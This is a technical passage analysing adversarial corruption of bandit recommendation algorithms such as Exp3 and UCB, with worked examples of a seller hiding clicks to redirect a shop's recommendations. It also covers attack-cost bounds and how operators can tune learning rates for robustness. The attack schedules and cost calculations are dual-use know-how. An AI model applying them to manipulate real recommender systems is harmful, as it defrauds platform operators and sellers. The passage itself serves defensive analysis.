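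Research on privacy also examines the effect of a single report. An algorithm is *differentially private* if changing the feedback from one round has only a limited effect on the probabilities of its choices, so that someone who sees the choices learns little about any one visitor. In *Achieving Privacy in the Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2017) derive a privacy loss of 2 per round for the reward form of Exp3, so one changed reward alters the probability of any choice in a later round by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. However, Asi, Raman and Talwar (2025) point out in *Faster Rates for Private Adversarial Bandits* that dividing by the selection probability makes the effect of one changed loss hard to bound, and that in some examples the effect on a single round grows with T.

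A false report also changes the selection probabilities by which Exp3 divides later, honest losses. Suppose both products start at 0.5 in the loss form, the learning rate is 0.1, and the attacker hides a click on A in the first round. The logarithm of the ratio of A's weight to B's is then −0.2 instead of 0. In the second round, the site shows A again and the visitor ignores it. The honest run divides this loss by 0.5, but the falsified run divides it by 0.45, so the gap between the two runs' logarithms widens from 0.2 to 0.222. As long as both runs draw the same arms, every honest missed click widens the gap, whether the site showed A or B. In the reward form with two arms, honest clicks narrow the gap instead, because a click raises an arm's weight by more when its probability is lower.

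In practice, the two runs do not keep drawing the same arms. After the hidden click, the site shows A less often, which offsets the larger estimates. Each later estimate is unbiased whatever probability the learner uses, so the false report still adds c/p to A's total when averaged over the draws.

### How long one false report lasts

Suppose that A's true loss is lower than B's by h in an average round. Since the estimates are unbiased, each honest round improves A's estimated total relative to B's by h on average. A false loss has set A back by c/p, so the number of honest rounds needed to undo it is about

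(c/p)/h = c/(ph).

The learning rate cancels out because it multiplies the false loss and the honest losses equally. The table gives the results for one hidden click (c = 1) and h = 0.5. The third column uses the textbook learning rate for a million visitors.

| A's probability when the attacker hides the click | Added to A's estimated total | A's probability just afterwards | Honest rounds to undo it |
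|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.4996 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.0492 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.000435 | **2,000** |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.00000002 | 20,000 |

The effect of hiding a click on a popular product disappears within a few visitors. Hiding a click does more damage when the learner rarely draws a good arm, such as a seasonal product that was unpopular until last week and has just become the better choice. The attacker can wait for one of the few occasions when the site shows that product and hide the click then.

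Undoing the report here means returning A to the probability it had before the click. Without the false report, the learner would have used those 2,000 rounds to move further towards A, so the report sets it back by that many rounds. If the run is long enough for A to take over eventually, the learner loses about 2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000 clicks to the delay. In general the amount lost is c/(ph) × h = c/p, which doesn't depend on the gap h because a smaller gap makes recovery slower but reduces the loss per round. A weak attacker has only a probability p of catching the arm, so the average amount lost is p × c/p = c, which fits the bound of 2C. If fewer than c/(ph) rounds remain, the learner doesn't recover before the run ends.

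The learning rate doesn't change the length of the delay, but it does change how large the delay is relative to the total learning time. Suppose every visitor would click on A and half would click on B, so that h is 0.5. At the textbook rate, the average honest improvement takes A's selection probability from 0.001 to 0.5 in about 16,600 rounds, and one hidden click at the start raises this to 18,600. At a rate of 0.1, A needs only about 140 rounds without the false report, but 2,140 with it. The higher rate is still faster, but the false report reduces its advantage from a factor of about 120 to about 9.

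The formula describes an average, and individual runs can differ considerably if visitors sometimes ignore A as well. Suppose A's average loss is 0.4 and B's is 0.9, which also makes h equal to 0.5. At a rate of 0.1, one hidden click at a probability of 0.001 leaves A with practically no chance of appearing. Only B then accumulates losses, at 0.9 per round, so A is back at 0.001 after about 1,100 rounds rather than 2,000. But if the site then shows A and the visitor really ignores it, A's estimated loss rises by another 1,000. When a good arm collapses like this, an operator can't tell from the selection probabilities alone whether a false report or an honest one caused it.

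The reward form limits the delay. A hidden click withholds c/p from A's estimated total reward, and honest rounds make up for it at the same average rate of h. Since p is at least γ/K, recovery from one false report takes at most about K/(γh) rounds. This is 20 rounds with two products, a gap of 0.5 and γ = 0.2, but roughly 4,450 with the γ of about 0.0009 recommended for a million visitors. The loss form has no such limit, because its selection probabilities have no fixed minimum.

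## Estimating how many plays an attacker can redirect

A single false report sets Exp3 back by a limited number of rounds, but an attacker who falsifies reports throughout the run can do much more. Ma and Zhou prove upper bounds on the number of rounds in which the learner still plays an arm other than the target and on the total change the attacker has to make. Their attacker is strong, so this total counts only changes to the reported losses of the arms drawn.

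### A target arm with some good results

The easier case assumes that the target's true loss never exceeds 1 − ρ, for some ρ above zero. The attacker reports the true loss when the learner plays the target and a loss of 1 when the learner plays any other arm. In every round, the target's reported loss is therefore at least ρ lower than that of any other arm.

Let N be the number of rounds in which the learner plays a non-target arm. The proof compares the learner with one that always plays the target:

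1. In rounds when the learner plays the target, the two receive the same loss.
2. In each of the other N rounds, the learner receives a loss of 1, while the target would have given at most 1 − ρ. The learner falls behind by at least ρ.
3. The learner's regret on the reported losses is therefore at least ρ × E[N].
4. Since the false losses might as well be real, Exp3's guarantee still limits this regret to √(2TK ln K).

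Dividing by ρ gives

E[N] ≤ √(2TK ln K)/ρ.

The attacker leaves the loss unchanged when the learner plays the target and changes it by at most 1 otherwise, so the expected total change is also at most √(2TK ln K)/ρ. With two arms, a million rounds and ρ = 0.5, the learner plays the non-target arm at most 1,665/0.5 = 3,330 times on average, or in 0.33% of rounds.

The only property of Exp3 that the proof uses is its regret guarantee, so the attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner runs. If the regret grows no faster than a constant times T^α, then the number of non-target plays and the total change the attacker makes to the losses also grow no faster than a constant times T^α. For Exp3, α is 1/2.

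In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) had already used this argument for learners that assume each arm's payoffs vary randomly around a fixed average. They also explain why the attacker lowers the other arms' reported payoffs instead of raising the target's. A successful attacker gets the target played in almost every round, so raising its payoffs would mean falsifying reports in almost every round. In *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021) extended the method to games with several learning players. There the person changing the payoffs may be benevolent, for example someone who wants every player to volunteer for a task that benefits them all.

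### Applying the bound to clicks

The assumption about ρ does not hold literally in the shop, because product B has a loss of 1 whenever the visitor would ignore it. The proof still works if visitors are independent and each would click on B with the same probability. Whether a visitor would click on B then does not depend on which product the site draws, so each showing of A puts the learner behind by B's click rate on average, and that rate replaces ρ.

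In the earlier example, half of all visitors would click on A and a tenth would click on B. The seller of B attacks by hiding every click on A, which requires acting in only half of the rounds that show A. The table gives the upper bounds on the averages when Exp3 uses the textbook learning rate for each horizon.

| Visitors | Showings of A, at most | Share of all showings | Hidden clicks, at most |
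|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,665 | 16.7% | 833 |
| 100,000 | 5,266 | 5.3% | 2,633 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,651 | 1.7% | **8,326** |

Across one million visitors, the site shows B at least 983,000 times and loses about 393,000 clicks compared with always showing A. It loses at least 47 real clicks for each hidden click.

The redirection takes time. A's reported loss averages 1 and B's averages 0.9, so A falls behind by 0.1 per round. If we ignore noise in the loss estimates, the textbook learning rate for a million visitors lowers A's selection probability from 50% to 10% after about 26,000 visitors and to 1% after about 55,000. By then the site has shown A about 8,200 times, half the limit in the table. Noise causes some further showings later.

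If an attacker stops early, the attack still affects later plays. After an attack lasting 100,000 visitors, A's estimated total loss is about 10,000 above B's. Honest reports then favour A by 0.4 per round, so it takes about 25,000 more visitors on average for the two totals to become equal. This recovery would take longer, relative to the length of the attack, if A's true advantage were smaller.

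### Why a better learner is easier to redirect

The limit on non-target plays is proportional to the learner's regret guarantee. Ma and Zhou conclude that an attacker can redirect an algorithm with lower regret faster and with less falsification. If the shop used a learner with ten times the regret bound, the limit over a million visitors would be about 166,500 showings of A instead of 16,650. A site that always picks between the two products with equal probability has very high regret, and no false report can redirect it.

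An algorithm achieves low regret by quickly abandoning arms with high reported losses. When the reports are false, it abandons a good arm just as quickly. Choosing an algorithm with a weaker guarantee doesn't necessarily protect the operator, because the guarantee is only an upper limit on regret. An algorithm may have a weak guarantee because its proof is loose, but in practice follow the reports as closely as Exp3 does.

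The exploration floor in the original reward form makes little difference at its recommended setting. It guarantees A about 450 showings in a million rounds, which leaves up to 99.95% of rounds for B.

### A near-tie that the guarantee cannot protect

In the shop, promoting B causes a large true regret. Ma and Zhou give an example where the regret is small. The target's loss exceeds the other arm's by only 1/√T per round, so always playing the target produces a regret of T × 1/√T = √T. Over a million rounds, the difference is 0.001 per round and the total regret is 1,000. This is below Exp3's guarantee of 1,665, so a learner could play the worse arm every round without violating the guarantee.

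For example, suppose visitors click on A 50% of the time and on B 49.9% of the time. With accurate reports, this difference is hard for Exp3 to detect, and it shows A to somewhat more than half of the visitors on average. If the attacker hides every click on A, the earlier bound implies that Exp3 shows A at most about 3,340 times in a million, so the attacker hides fewer than 1,700 clicks. B's share rises from just under half to more than 99.6%.

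The shop would hardly notice the loss, which is at most 1,000 clicks out of about 500,000, because chance alone makes the total vary with a standard deviation of about 500. A modified algorithm whose regret stays of order √T under attack would limit the shop's loss, but it could still leave A with almost no visitors. An operator who owes sellers fair treatment therefore needs both a regret bound and a limit on how far an attacker can shift the shares of visitors.

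### A target arm that always does badly

If no visitor ever clicks on B, its true loss is 1 in every round. Reporting a loss of 1 for A then produces only a tie, so ρ is zero and the bound gives no limit. The attacker also has to make B look better by inventing clicks on it. These changes fall in the rounds when the site shows B, which are nearly all rounds if the attack succeeds. Lowering B's reported loss by 0.5 each time would take a total change of almost 500,000 over a million visitors.

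The attacker can reduce this cost by making the improvement smaller, but the learner then takes longer to abandon A. Suppose the attacker lowers B's reported loss by a fixed amount δ and reports A's loss as 1. Write U for the learner's regret guarantee. The earlier proof, with δ in place of ρ, limits the non-target plays to U/δ, and therefore

expected total change ≤ U/δ + δT.

The table shows this for Exp3 with two products and a million visitors, where U is 1,665.

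| Improvement δ | Showings of A, at most | Cost of changing A's reports, at most | Cost of changing B's reports, at most | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 166,500 | 166,500 | 10,000 | 176,500 |
| 0.04 | 41,600 | 41,600 | 40,000 | **81,600** |
| 0.2 | 8,300 | 8,300 | 200,000 | 208,300 |

The total is lowest when its two terms are equal, at δ = √(U/T), or about 0.041 here. For click data, an improvement of 0.04 means inventing a click in 4% of B's showings. By the same calculation, inventing clicks is worthwhile only if B's true click rate is below about 4%. Above that rate, the attacker does better to hide clicks on A and leave B's reports unchanged.

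At the best δ, each term is √(UT). If the regret is of order T^α, √(UT) is of order T^((1+α)/2). This gives T^(3/4) for Exp3 and T^(1/2) in the easier case, or about 31,600 and 1,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

Ma and Zhou's attacker doesn't need to know the horizon, because the improvement shrinks over time. In round t, the attacker reports a loss of at most 1 − t^(α+ε−1) for the target, where ε is between 0 and 1 − α. If the true loss is already that low, the attacker leaves it alone. The improvements over all rounds sum to order T^(α+ε), which limits the total amount by which the attacker changes the target's losses. The improvement is smallest in the last round, where it equals T^(α+ε−1), and dividing the regret by this gives a number of non-target plays of order T^(1−ε).

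A larger ε therefore redirects more plays but costs more. For Exp3, an ε of 0.4 leaves non-target plays of order T^0.6 at a cost of order T^0.9. With an ε of 0.1, the non-target plays are of order T^0.9 and account for most of the cost. The total cost grows most slowly when 1 − ε = α + ε, which gives ε = (1 − α)/2. For Exp3, ε is then 0.25 and the improvement is t^(−1/4), which falls to 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and to 0.032 after a million. Ma and colleagues had used the same shrinking improvement in their work on games.

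These are upper bounds on what the attacker needs. Ma and Zhou also prove a lower bound, which matters for choosing the learning rate, but it does not match the upper bound in the harder case.

### What happened in simulations of Exp3

Ma and Zhou tested both attacks on Exp3 with two arms over horizons from 1,000 to 1,000,000 rounds, averaging ten trials at each horizon. The table gives the results for a million rounds. The harder case uses ε = 0.25.

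| | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| True loss of the target | 0.5 | 1 |
| True loss of the other arm | 0 | 0 |
| Target's share of plays without attack | 1.5% | 0.81% |
| Target's share of plays under attack | **98.5%** | **92.4%** |
| Total change to the losses | about 14,500 | about 114,000 |
| Change per redirected play | 0.015 | 0.12 |

In the easier case, each play of the other arm adds 1 to the attack cost and other plays add nothing, so the cost almost equals the number of non-target plays. In the harder case, the learner played the other arm about 76,000 times, which accounts for two thirds of the cost. The remaining 38,000 or so came from improving the target's reports. The cost formula predicts this part well, since summing t^(−1/4) over a million rounds gives about 42,000.

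The simulations had more non-target plays than the textbook learning rate allows. At that rate, the average in the easier case could be at most 3,330, but the simulations averaged about 14,500. In the harder case without an attack, the learner played the worse arm in 0.81% of rounds and lost 1 each time. Its regret was therefore about 8,100, which is also above the 1,665 guaranteed at that rate.

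Ma and Zhou do not state their learning rate, but the general bound, ln K/η + ηTK/2, narrows it down. If they used the loss form with a constant rate, the bound reaches 8,100 only when η is below about 0.00009 or above about 0.008, so their rate was either roughly a tenth of the textbook value of 0.00083 or less, or roughly ten times that value or more.

Exposure estimates based on the simulations would be too low for a well-tuned learner. At the textbook rate, the same attack in the easier case would give the target at least 99.7% of plays on average, while changing the losses by a total of at most 3,330 instead of 14,500. In the harder case, dividing 1,665 by the final improvement of 0.032 gives an upper limit of about 52,700 non-target plays. The target would therefore get at least 94.7% of plays, and the total change to the losses would be at most about 95,000.

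The simulations also used constant losses, which are easier to learn from than clicks. They confirm that the attack works on an Exp3 learner, but they don't show how much the outcome varies with real visitors. Ma and Zhou ran the same tests on ExpRb, a variant designed to withstand corruption, which a later section covers.

### The same plan under a weak attacker's budget

Hiding every click on A over a million visitors would require a budget of about 500,000 for a weak attacker, compared with at most 8,326 for a strong attacker.

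The earlier bound on true regret under a weak attack, √(2TK ln K) + 2C, also limits how many plays the attacker can redirect. If the target is worse than the best arm by h per round on average, each play of it adds h to the regret, so

expected plays of the target ≤ (√(2TK ln K) + 2C)/h.

In the shop, h is 0.4. Without an attack, the formula limits B to about 4,160 showings in a million. A weak budget of 500 raises this limit by 2,500, to about 6,660. To get B shown to nearly everyone, the attacker would need a budget of almost 200,000, even if every unit had its maximum effect.

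The formula gives no useful limit in the near-tie, where h is 0.001, because the limit exceeds a million showings even with a budget of zero.

### Learners that assume random losses

Many bandit algorithms assume that each arm has a fixed average payoff, and attackers can redirect some of these algorithms with much less falsification. Jun and colleagues attacked two of them. An *ε-greedy* learner usually plays the arm with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. A *UCB* (upper confidence bound) learner adds to each arm's average a bonus that is larger for arms it has tried less often, then plays the arm with the highest total.

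Jun and colleagues proved that an attacker can manipulate both ε-greedy and UCB by changing the rewards by a total of order log T. In their simulations with two arms, the ε-greedy learner played the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, and in only 6 without it. The UCB learner played it in all but 2 of ten million rounds under attack, and in only 156 without it. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the total change needed against UCB to order √(log T) and proved that the attacker can't do much better. Against ε-greedy, the attacker needs order log T, and Zuo suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit because it doesn't randomize.

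At a million rounds, log T is about 14, while √T is 1,000. Part of the difference comes from how the learners explore. UCB and ε-greedy rely on stable averages, so they soon stop trying an arm that looks bad, which leaves the attacker few reports to falsify. The comparison also favours the attackers of 2018 and 2020 because they can change a payoff by any amount, and a single large change can distort an arm's average for a very long time. Ma and Zhou's attacker has to keep every report between 0 and 1.

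*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on UCB under such limits and finds the same two cases as for Exp3. The attacker adds fake records, each with a valid payoff, to the learner's history before deployment and can do nothing afterwards. If the target's average payoff is clearly above the worst possible payoff, the attacker needs on the order of K log T records. If it is at or very near the worst payoff, the number rises to the order of T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3).

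In the harder case, the smallest attack on UCB uses about two thirds of its records to promote the target and one third to disparage its competitors. For Exp3, the calculation above splits the attacker's effort equally between the two. The splits differ because the effort needed to suppress the competitors grows as 1/δ for Exp3 but as 1/δ² for UCB, so an attacker facing UCB benefits from putting a larger share of the effort into raising δ.

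Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on film ratings, with a target film that only 11 of 669 viewers had rated 4 or higher. After deployment, UCB chose this film in every round of every run. Under an attack that only lowered the competitors' ratings, the learner chose other films nearly half the time, even with a million rounds.

An operator also has to ask whether the attack Ma and Zhou analyse is feasible. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, argue that nobody outside a recommendation platform can keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real customers. Outsiders can register fake accounts and add false ratings, but they can't remove the genuine ones. The same objection applies to the shop, where a bot that ignores product A adds a bad report but doesn't erase a real customer's click.

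The figures for Exp3 therefore apply to an attacker with access to the feedback channel. Jun and colleagues say an attacker could gain this access in a large system either where the system matches each payoff to the arm it played or where it sends the matched records to the module that updates the learner.

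## Setting the learning rate

The textbook learning rate minimizes Exp3's regret bound when every report is true. Against a weak attacker with a budget of C, the bound becomes

R ≤ ln K/η + ηTK/2 + 2C.

The last term doesn't contain η, so the same rate minimizes this bound for any budget. The choice is harder against a strong attacker, because the learning rate limits how far each false report can lower an arm's selection probability and so affects how many false reports the attacker needs.

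### A lower limit on an arm's plays

Ma and Zhou prove a lower limit on how often the loss form of Exp3 plays any given arm, with or without an attack. Write S(a) for the total loss reported on arm a in the rounds when the learner plays it, N(a) for the number of those rounds, and p₁(a) for the arm's initial selection probability, normally 1/K. Then

E[N(a)] ≥ T × (p₁(a) − η × E[S(a)]).

The proof follows the arm's selection probability from one round to the next:

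1. The new probability is the arm's new weight divided by the new sum of weights. Weights never rise in the loss form, so the new sum is no larger than the old one, and pₜ₊₁(a) ≥ pₜ(a) × exp(−η ℓ̂ₜ(a)).
2. Since exp(−x) ≥ 1 − x, the right side is at least pₜ(a) − η × pₜ(a) × ℓ̂ₜ(a).
3. If the learner drew arm a, its estimate is the reported loss divided by pₜ(a), so pₜ(a) × ℓ̂ₜ(a) is just the reported loss. If the learner drew another arm, the product is zero. The probability therefore falls by at most η times the loss reported on the arm.
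4. Over the whole run, these falls add up to at most η × S(a), so the probability never drops below p₁(a) − η × S(a). The expected number of plays is the sum of the arm's expected probabilities over all T rounds, which gives the result.

Ma and Zhou average over the random draws at each step, but the limit on the probability holds in every run, whether the attacker acts before or after the draw. An operator can therefore check against it during a run. With two arms and a learning rate of 0.000833, an arm with a total reported loss of 100 is still selected with probability at least 0.417.

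The limit is informative only for an arm with very little reported loss. The table gives this limit for two arms, a million rounds and the textbook learning rate.

| Total loss reported on the arm | Expected plays, at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 |
| 60 | 450,000 |
| 300 | 250,000 |
| 600 or more | practically no limit |

In the shop, half of all visitors ignore product A, so honest reports alone bring its total loss to 600 after about 1,200 showings. The lemma guarantees nothing from then on. Even where it applies, its guarantee is conservative. An arm that never has a loss is guaranteed only half of the plays, although Exp3 would soon play it almost every time if the other arm did worse.

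### The least an attacker has to change

Suppose that every visitor would click on A and half would click on B. A's true loss is always 0, so any loss reported on it is false. The lemma then gives a floor on the cost of an attack. To hold A to a share s of all rounds, the attacker needs

expected total change ≥ (1/K − s)/η.

An attacker must therefore hide at least about 1/(Kη) clicks to drive A out almost completely. At the textbook rate for a million visitors, that is 600 clicks, and reducing A's share to a tenth takes at least 480. These lower bounds hold even if the attacker knows the algorithm, the learning rate and the current selection probabilities. They also hold for a weak attacker, because its budget count is never smaller than the strong attacker's.

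With two arms, the floor is not far below what an attacker needs. Hiding a click lowers both A's weight and the sum of the weights, so A's probability p falls by about η × (1 − p) rather than the full η. Lowering p from 0.5 to nearly zero therefore takes about ln 2/η, or 833, hidden clicks, even if no visitor ever ignores B. If half of the visitors ignore B, each report that they did so raises p slightly. Leaving noise aside, an attacker who hides every click on A then needs to hide about 1,665.

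With more arms, each starts at a lower probability and takes fewer hidden clicks to suppress. For ten products, the textbook learning rate is 0.000679, and driving out one flawless product takes at least 147 hidden clicks. If its nine competitors are also flawless, summing the lemma over all nine raises this minimum to 0.9/η, or about 1,330. An operator could protect a trusted product by giving it more weight at the start, but the others would then take fewer hidden clicks to suppress. In the two-product case, starting A at a probability of 0.9 raises its minimum to 1,080 and lowers B's to 120.

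### Slow movement and noise

The same attack also has a ceiling, since dividing the regret guarantee by ρ limits how often the learner still plays the non-target arms. For a general learning rate, the ceiling is

E[non-target plays] ≤ (ln K/η + ηTK/2)/ρ.

The expected total change has the same ceiling.

As in the honest regret bound, the first term comes from the slow movement of the weights and the second from noise. For two arms that start out equal, ln 2/(ηρ) is exactly the number of times the learner would play A as A's probability fell, if the estimates had no noise and the attack lasted long enough.

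Noise causes more plays of A later on. When the attacker hides a click on one of A's rare showings, the site almost stops showing A. Only B then collects losses, so A's weight rises relative to B's until the site shows A again and the attacker has to hide another click. At a learning rate of 0.00833, the ratio of A's weight to B's grows by a factor of e about every 240 visitors. At 0.0000833, this takes about 24,000 visitors, so A returns much less often.

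The table compares three learning rates for two arms, a million rounds and ρ = 0.5. The floor applies when the non-target arm's true loss is always 0.

| Learning rate | Honest regret, at most | Total change to drive out the arm, at least | Non-target plays, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00833 | 8,410 | 60 | 16,800 |
| 0.000833 (textbook) | 1,665 | **600** | 3,330 |
| 0.0000833 | 8,410 | **6,000** | 16,800 |

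The highest and lowest rates have the same regret bound, but the attack floor is a hundred times higher at the lowest rate. These bounds therefore give no reason to go above the textbook rate. Dividing the textbook rate by ten raises the attack floor tenfold and the regret bound under honest losses about fivefold.

At the highest rate, the lower and upper bounds on the damage from the attack are far apart. The upper bound is somewhat pessimistic there, because the proof sums the squares of the reported losses and the standard bound uses an average square of 1 for both A and B. With clicks, the squares average 1 for A under attack but only 0.5 for B. Using these values lowers the upper bound from 16,800 to about 12,700. At the lowest rate, the upper bound is only 2.8 times the lower bound, so the operator can estimate the damage fairly well.

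The regret bound alone left two possible ranges for the learning rate η in Ma and Zhou's simulations, below about 0.00009 or above about 0.008. The lemma adds a lower limit of about 0.00006. In the harder case without an attack, the worse arm had a loss of 1 in every round and the learner played it 8,070 times in a million, so the lemma requires 8,070 ≥ 1,000,000 × (0.5 − 8,070η).

The high rates can be ruled out too. The better arm never had a loss in that case, so its weight stayed at 1, and each play of the worse arm raised that arm's estimated total by at least 1. At a rate of 0.008, the worse arm's selection probability after 2,000 plays would be below exp(−16), or about one in nine million. The learner would hardly ever have played it again and could not have reached 8,070 plays. If the simulations ran the constant-rate loss form printed in Ma and Zhou's appendix, their rate was close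 to the bottom row of the table. In the easier case, which has the same losses as the table, the attacker changed the losses by a total of about 14,500, which is between the floor of 6,000 and the ceiling of 16,800.

### When a smaller rate is worth its price

Suppose the operator expects a strong attacker to hide at most 2,000 clicks on a product that every visitor would click on. At the textbook rate, this is enough to push the product's selection probability close to zero for a time. At a tenth of that rate, 2,000 hidden clicks lower the probability from 0.5 by at most 0.167, so it never falls below 0.333. Each hidden click therefore adds at most 3 to the product's estimated total loss, and all 2,000 add at most 6,000. If half of the visitors would click on the other product, honest reports offset this in about 12,000 rounds.

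More generally, a budget of C can't push such a product below half of its initial probability if

η ≤ 1/(2KC).

With two products and a million visitors, the textbook rate meets this condition for budgets up to 300. A budget of 2,000 requires lowering the rate to 0.000125, which raises the regret bound under honest losses from 1,665 to about 5,670.

This rule doesn't work for the shop's usual click rates of 50% for A and 10% for B, because genuine misses soon use up the lemma's allowance. The operator can still make a rough estimate by ignoring noise. The table assumes a million visitors and an attacker who hides every click on A throughout the run.

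| | Textbook rate | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks lost while learning, without an attack | 830 | 8,330 |
| Showings of A under attack | 8,330 | 83,300 |
| Clicks the attacker has to hide | 4,160 | 41,600 |
| Clicks the shop loses under attack | 397,000 | 367,000 |

The clicks lost to slow learning rise tenfold here, but the regret bound rises only fivefold, because the textbook bound allows as much for noise as for slow learning, while the estimate of lost clicks includes only slow learning. The smaller rate loses the shop about 7,500 clicks if nobody attacks and saves about 30,000 if somebody does. On these figures, it is the better choice if the operator thinks the chance of such an attack is above one in five.

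The smaller rate saves only a small part of the total loss, because an attacker with enough budget eventually succeeds at either rate. It helps much more if the attacker can hide 4,160 clicks but not 41,600. An operator can therefore choose a rate much better if they know roughly how many reports an outsider could falsify, rather than only that attacks happen.

Ma and Zhou's theorem extends the trade-off to longer runs. They set η = βT^(−α), where β is a constant and α is at least 1/2 and below 1. Exp3's regret bound is then

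(ln K/β) T^α + (βK/2) T^(1−α),

which is of order T^α because α is at least 1 − α. The cost floor, 1/(Kη), becomes T^α/(βK) and is also of order T^α. The textbook rate has α = 1/2. With the same β, the bottom row of the earlier table corresponds to α = 2/3. The next table shows what the two choices mean for two arms.

| Horizon | α | Honest regret, at most | Attack cost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
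| 1,000,000 | 1/2 | 1,665 | 600 |
| 1,000,000 | 2/3 | 8,410 | 6,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1/2 | 5,270 | 1,900 |
| 10,000,000 | 2/3 | 38,800 | 27,900 |

The lower bound on the attack cost and the regret bound grow at the same rate, so an operator can't make the attack cost proportional to the horizon T and still have regret per round go to zero. With α = 1, both bounds would be proportional to T, and the learner would barely react to its feedback.

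The theorem concerns attackers who do not know which algorithm they face. Any attack that succeeds against every algorithm with regret of order T^α must change the losses by a total of at least order T^α when used against Exp3 with this learning rate. In the easier case, where the target sometimes does well, this lower bound matches the total change made by Ma and Zhou's attack up to a constant. When the target always does badly, their attack makes a larger total change than the lower bound, and nobody knows whether an attack could succeed with less. The gap is largest at α = 1/2 and closes as α approaches 1.

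An attacker who knows that the learner is something other than Exp3 may get by with much less, as the attacks on UCB show.

### Rates that fall during the run

An operator who doesn't know the horizon can use the falling rate ηₜ = √(ln K/(tK)), which makes the regret bound about 41% higher.

There are two ways to use a falling rate, and they respond differently to false reports. One multiplies the whole estimated total by the current rate:

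weight = exp(−ηₜ × (ℓ̂₁ + ℓ̂₂ + … + ℓ̂ₜ₋₁)).

The other multiplies each loss by the rate of the round in which it arrived:

weight = exp(−(η₁ℓ̂₁ + η₂ℓ̂₂ + … + ηₜ₋₁ℓ̂ₜ₋₁)).

The two formulas are the same if the rate is constant. If the rate falls, applying it to each loss in turn makes old losses count for more than recent ones, as mentioned earlier. Suppose an attacker hides a click in round 100. If the learner applies the rate to the whole total, an honest loss in round 10,000 counts as much as the false one. If it applies the rate to each loss in turn, the honest loss counts only a tenth as much, because the rate has fallen from 0.059 to 0.0059. An honest loss in round 1,000,000 counts a hundredth as much.

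Both methods make the start of a run more exposed to manipulation. With two arms, the falling rate stays above the textbook constant rate for a million-round run until round 500,000. Suppose every visitor would click on A and half would click on B, and the attacker hides every click on A from the first round. After 100 rounds, A's estimated total loss is about 50 higher than B's on average. With this gap, the learner selects A with probability 0.49 at the constant rate, but only 0.05 if it applies the falling rate to the whole total. A falling rate is therefore safer when the operator can check the earliest feedback by other means.

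The lemma on minimum plays holds for a constant rate. It also holds when the learner applies a falling rate to each loss in turn, but each report then has its own limit on how far it can lower an arm's probability. A hidden click in round 100 can lower A's probability by up to 5.9 percentage points, compared with 0.08 points at the constant rate. The proof fails when the learner applies the falling rate to the total loss. Each reduction of the rate then makes the probabilities more equal, so the leading arm can lose probability even if no report is falsified.

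### Results for learners that see every loss

More precise results exist for the problem in which the learner sees the reported losses of all arms after every round. The exponential-weights algorithm for this problem works like Exp3, but it doesn't have to divide by the selection probability. The results below show how the choice of rate can interact with false reports, though they are not guarantees for Exp3 or for bandit feedback in general.

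In *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020) assume that the true losses are random with fixed averages, and that the best arm's average is at least Δ lower than any other's. An attacker then changes the losses, with a budget C that works like a weak attacker's budget in the bandit problem. They measure regret on the true losses.

If the operator knows Δ, a constant rate of Δ/2 keeps the regret below 4 ln K/Δ + 4C, however long the run is. Applying a falling rate of √(ln K/t) to the cumulative loss gives a bound of the same order, ln K/Δ + C, without knowledge of Δ or C. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For instance, if an attacker reports a loss of zero for both of two arms during the first C rounds, the learner cannot tell them apart and picks the worse arm about half the time.

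Without corruption, applying a falling rate to each loss in turn works nearly as well. Amir and colleagues prove that with corruption, the regret can reach at least order C/Δ, provided C is not very small. In their example, the attacker makes the better of two arms look as bad as possible and the other look as good as possible for the first C rounds, then stops.

With C = 100 and Δ = 0.1, the better arm falls 100 behind and then catches up by 0.1 per round on average. If the learner applies the rate to the whole total, the arms are level after about 1,100 rounds. If it applies the rate to each loss in turn, the later honest losses count for less and less, and the arms are not level until about round 12,100. A learner that plays the worse arm all this time loses about 110 in the first case and 1,210 in the second. Amir and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with random losses and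 gaps between 0.05 and 0.4, where applying the rate to each loss gave much higher regret under corruption, though lower regret without it.

Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, obtains a smaller bound for falling rates applied to the whole total. It is of order

ln K/Δ + √(C ln K/Δ),

and no algorithm can achieve a better order without further assumptions. With two arms, Δ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, this is about 90 if we ignore constants, whereas the bound of Amir and colleagues is about 1,000. However, Ito measures regret on the altered losses. Converting the result to true losses adds up to 2C, which brings it back to the order of the earlier bound. For an operator whose visitors really did click, the smaller bound is no improvement.

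Ito also shows that a rate based on how much the observed losses have varied so far achieves the same order. Adapting the rate to possibly false feedback therefore need not be harmful, at least when the true losses are random and the budget counts the largest change in each round.

### A budget for each arm

The outcome is different when the attacker has a separate budget for every arm. In *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts*, Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026) allow the attacker to change each arm's losses by a total of up to C. The true losses needn't be random, but in the main results at least one arm has a true loss of zero in every round, so the learner's total true loss equals its regret.

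The separate budgets let the attacker deceive the learner about one group of arms after another. Suppose there are 1,024 arms and C is 100. For the first 100 rounds, half of the arms have a loss of 1, but the attacker reports 0. The attacker then lets the learner see that those arms are bad and repeats the deception with half of the remaining 512. After ten stages, one good arm is left. The learner had an even chance of picking a bad arm in each of the 1,000 rounds, so it lost about 500, although the attacker changed no arm's losses by more than 100 in total. In general, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below order C ln K.

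For exponential weights with any constant rate, Sima and colleagues prove a bound of order

ln K/η + ηC² + C ln K.

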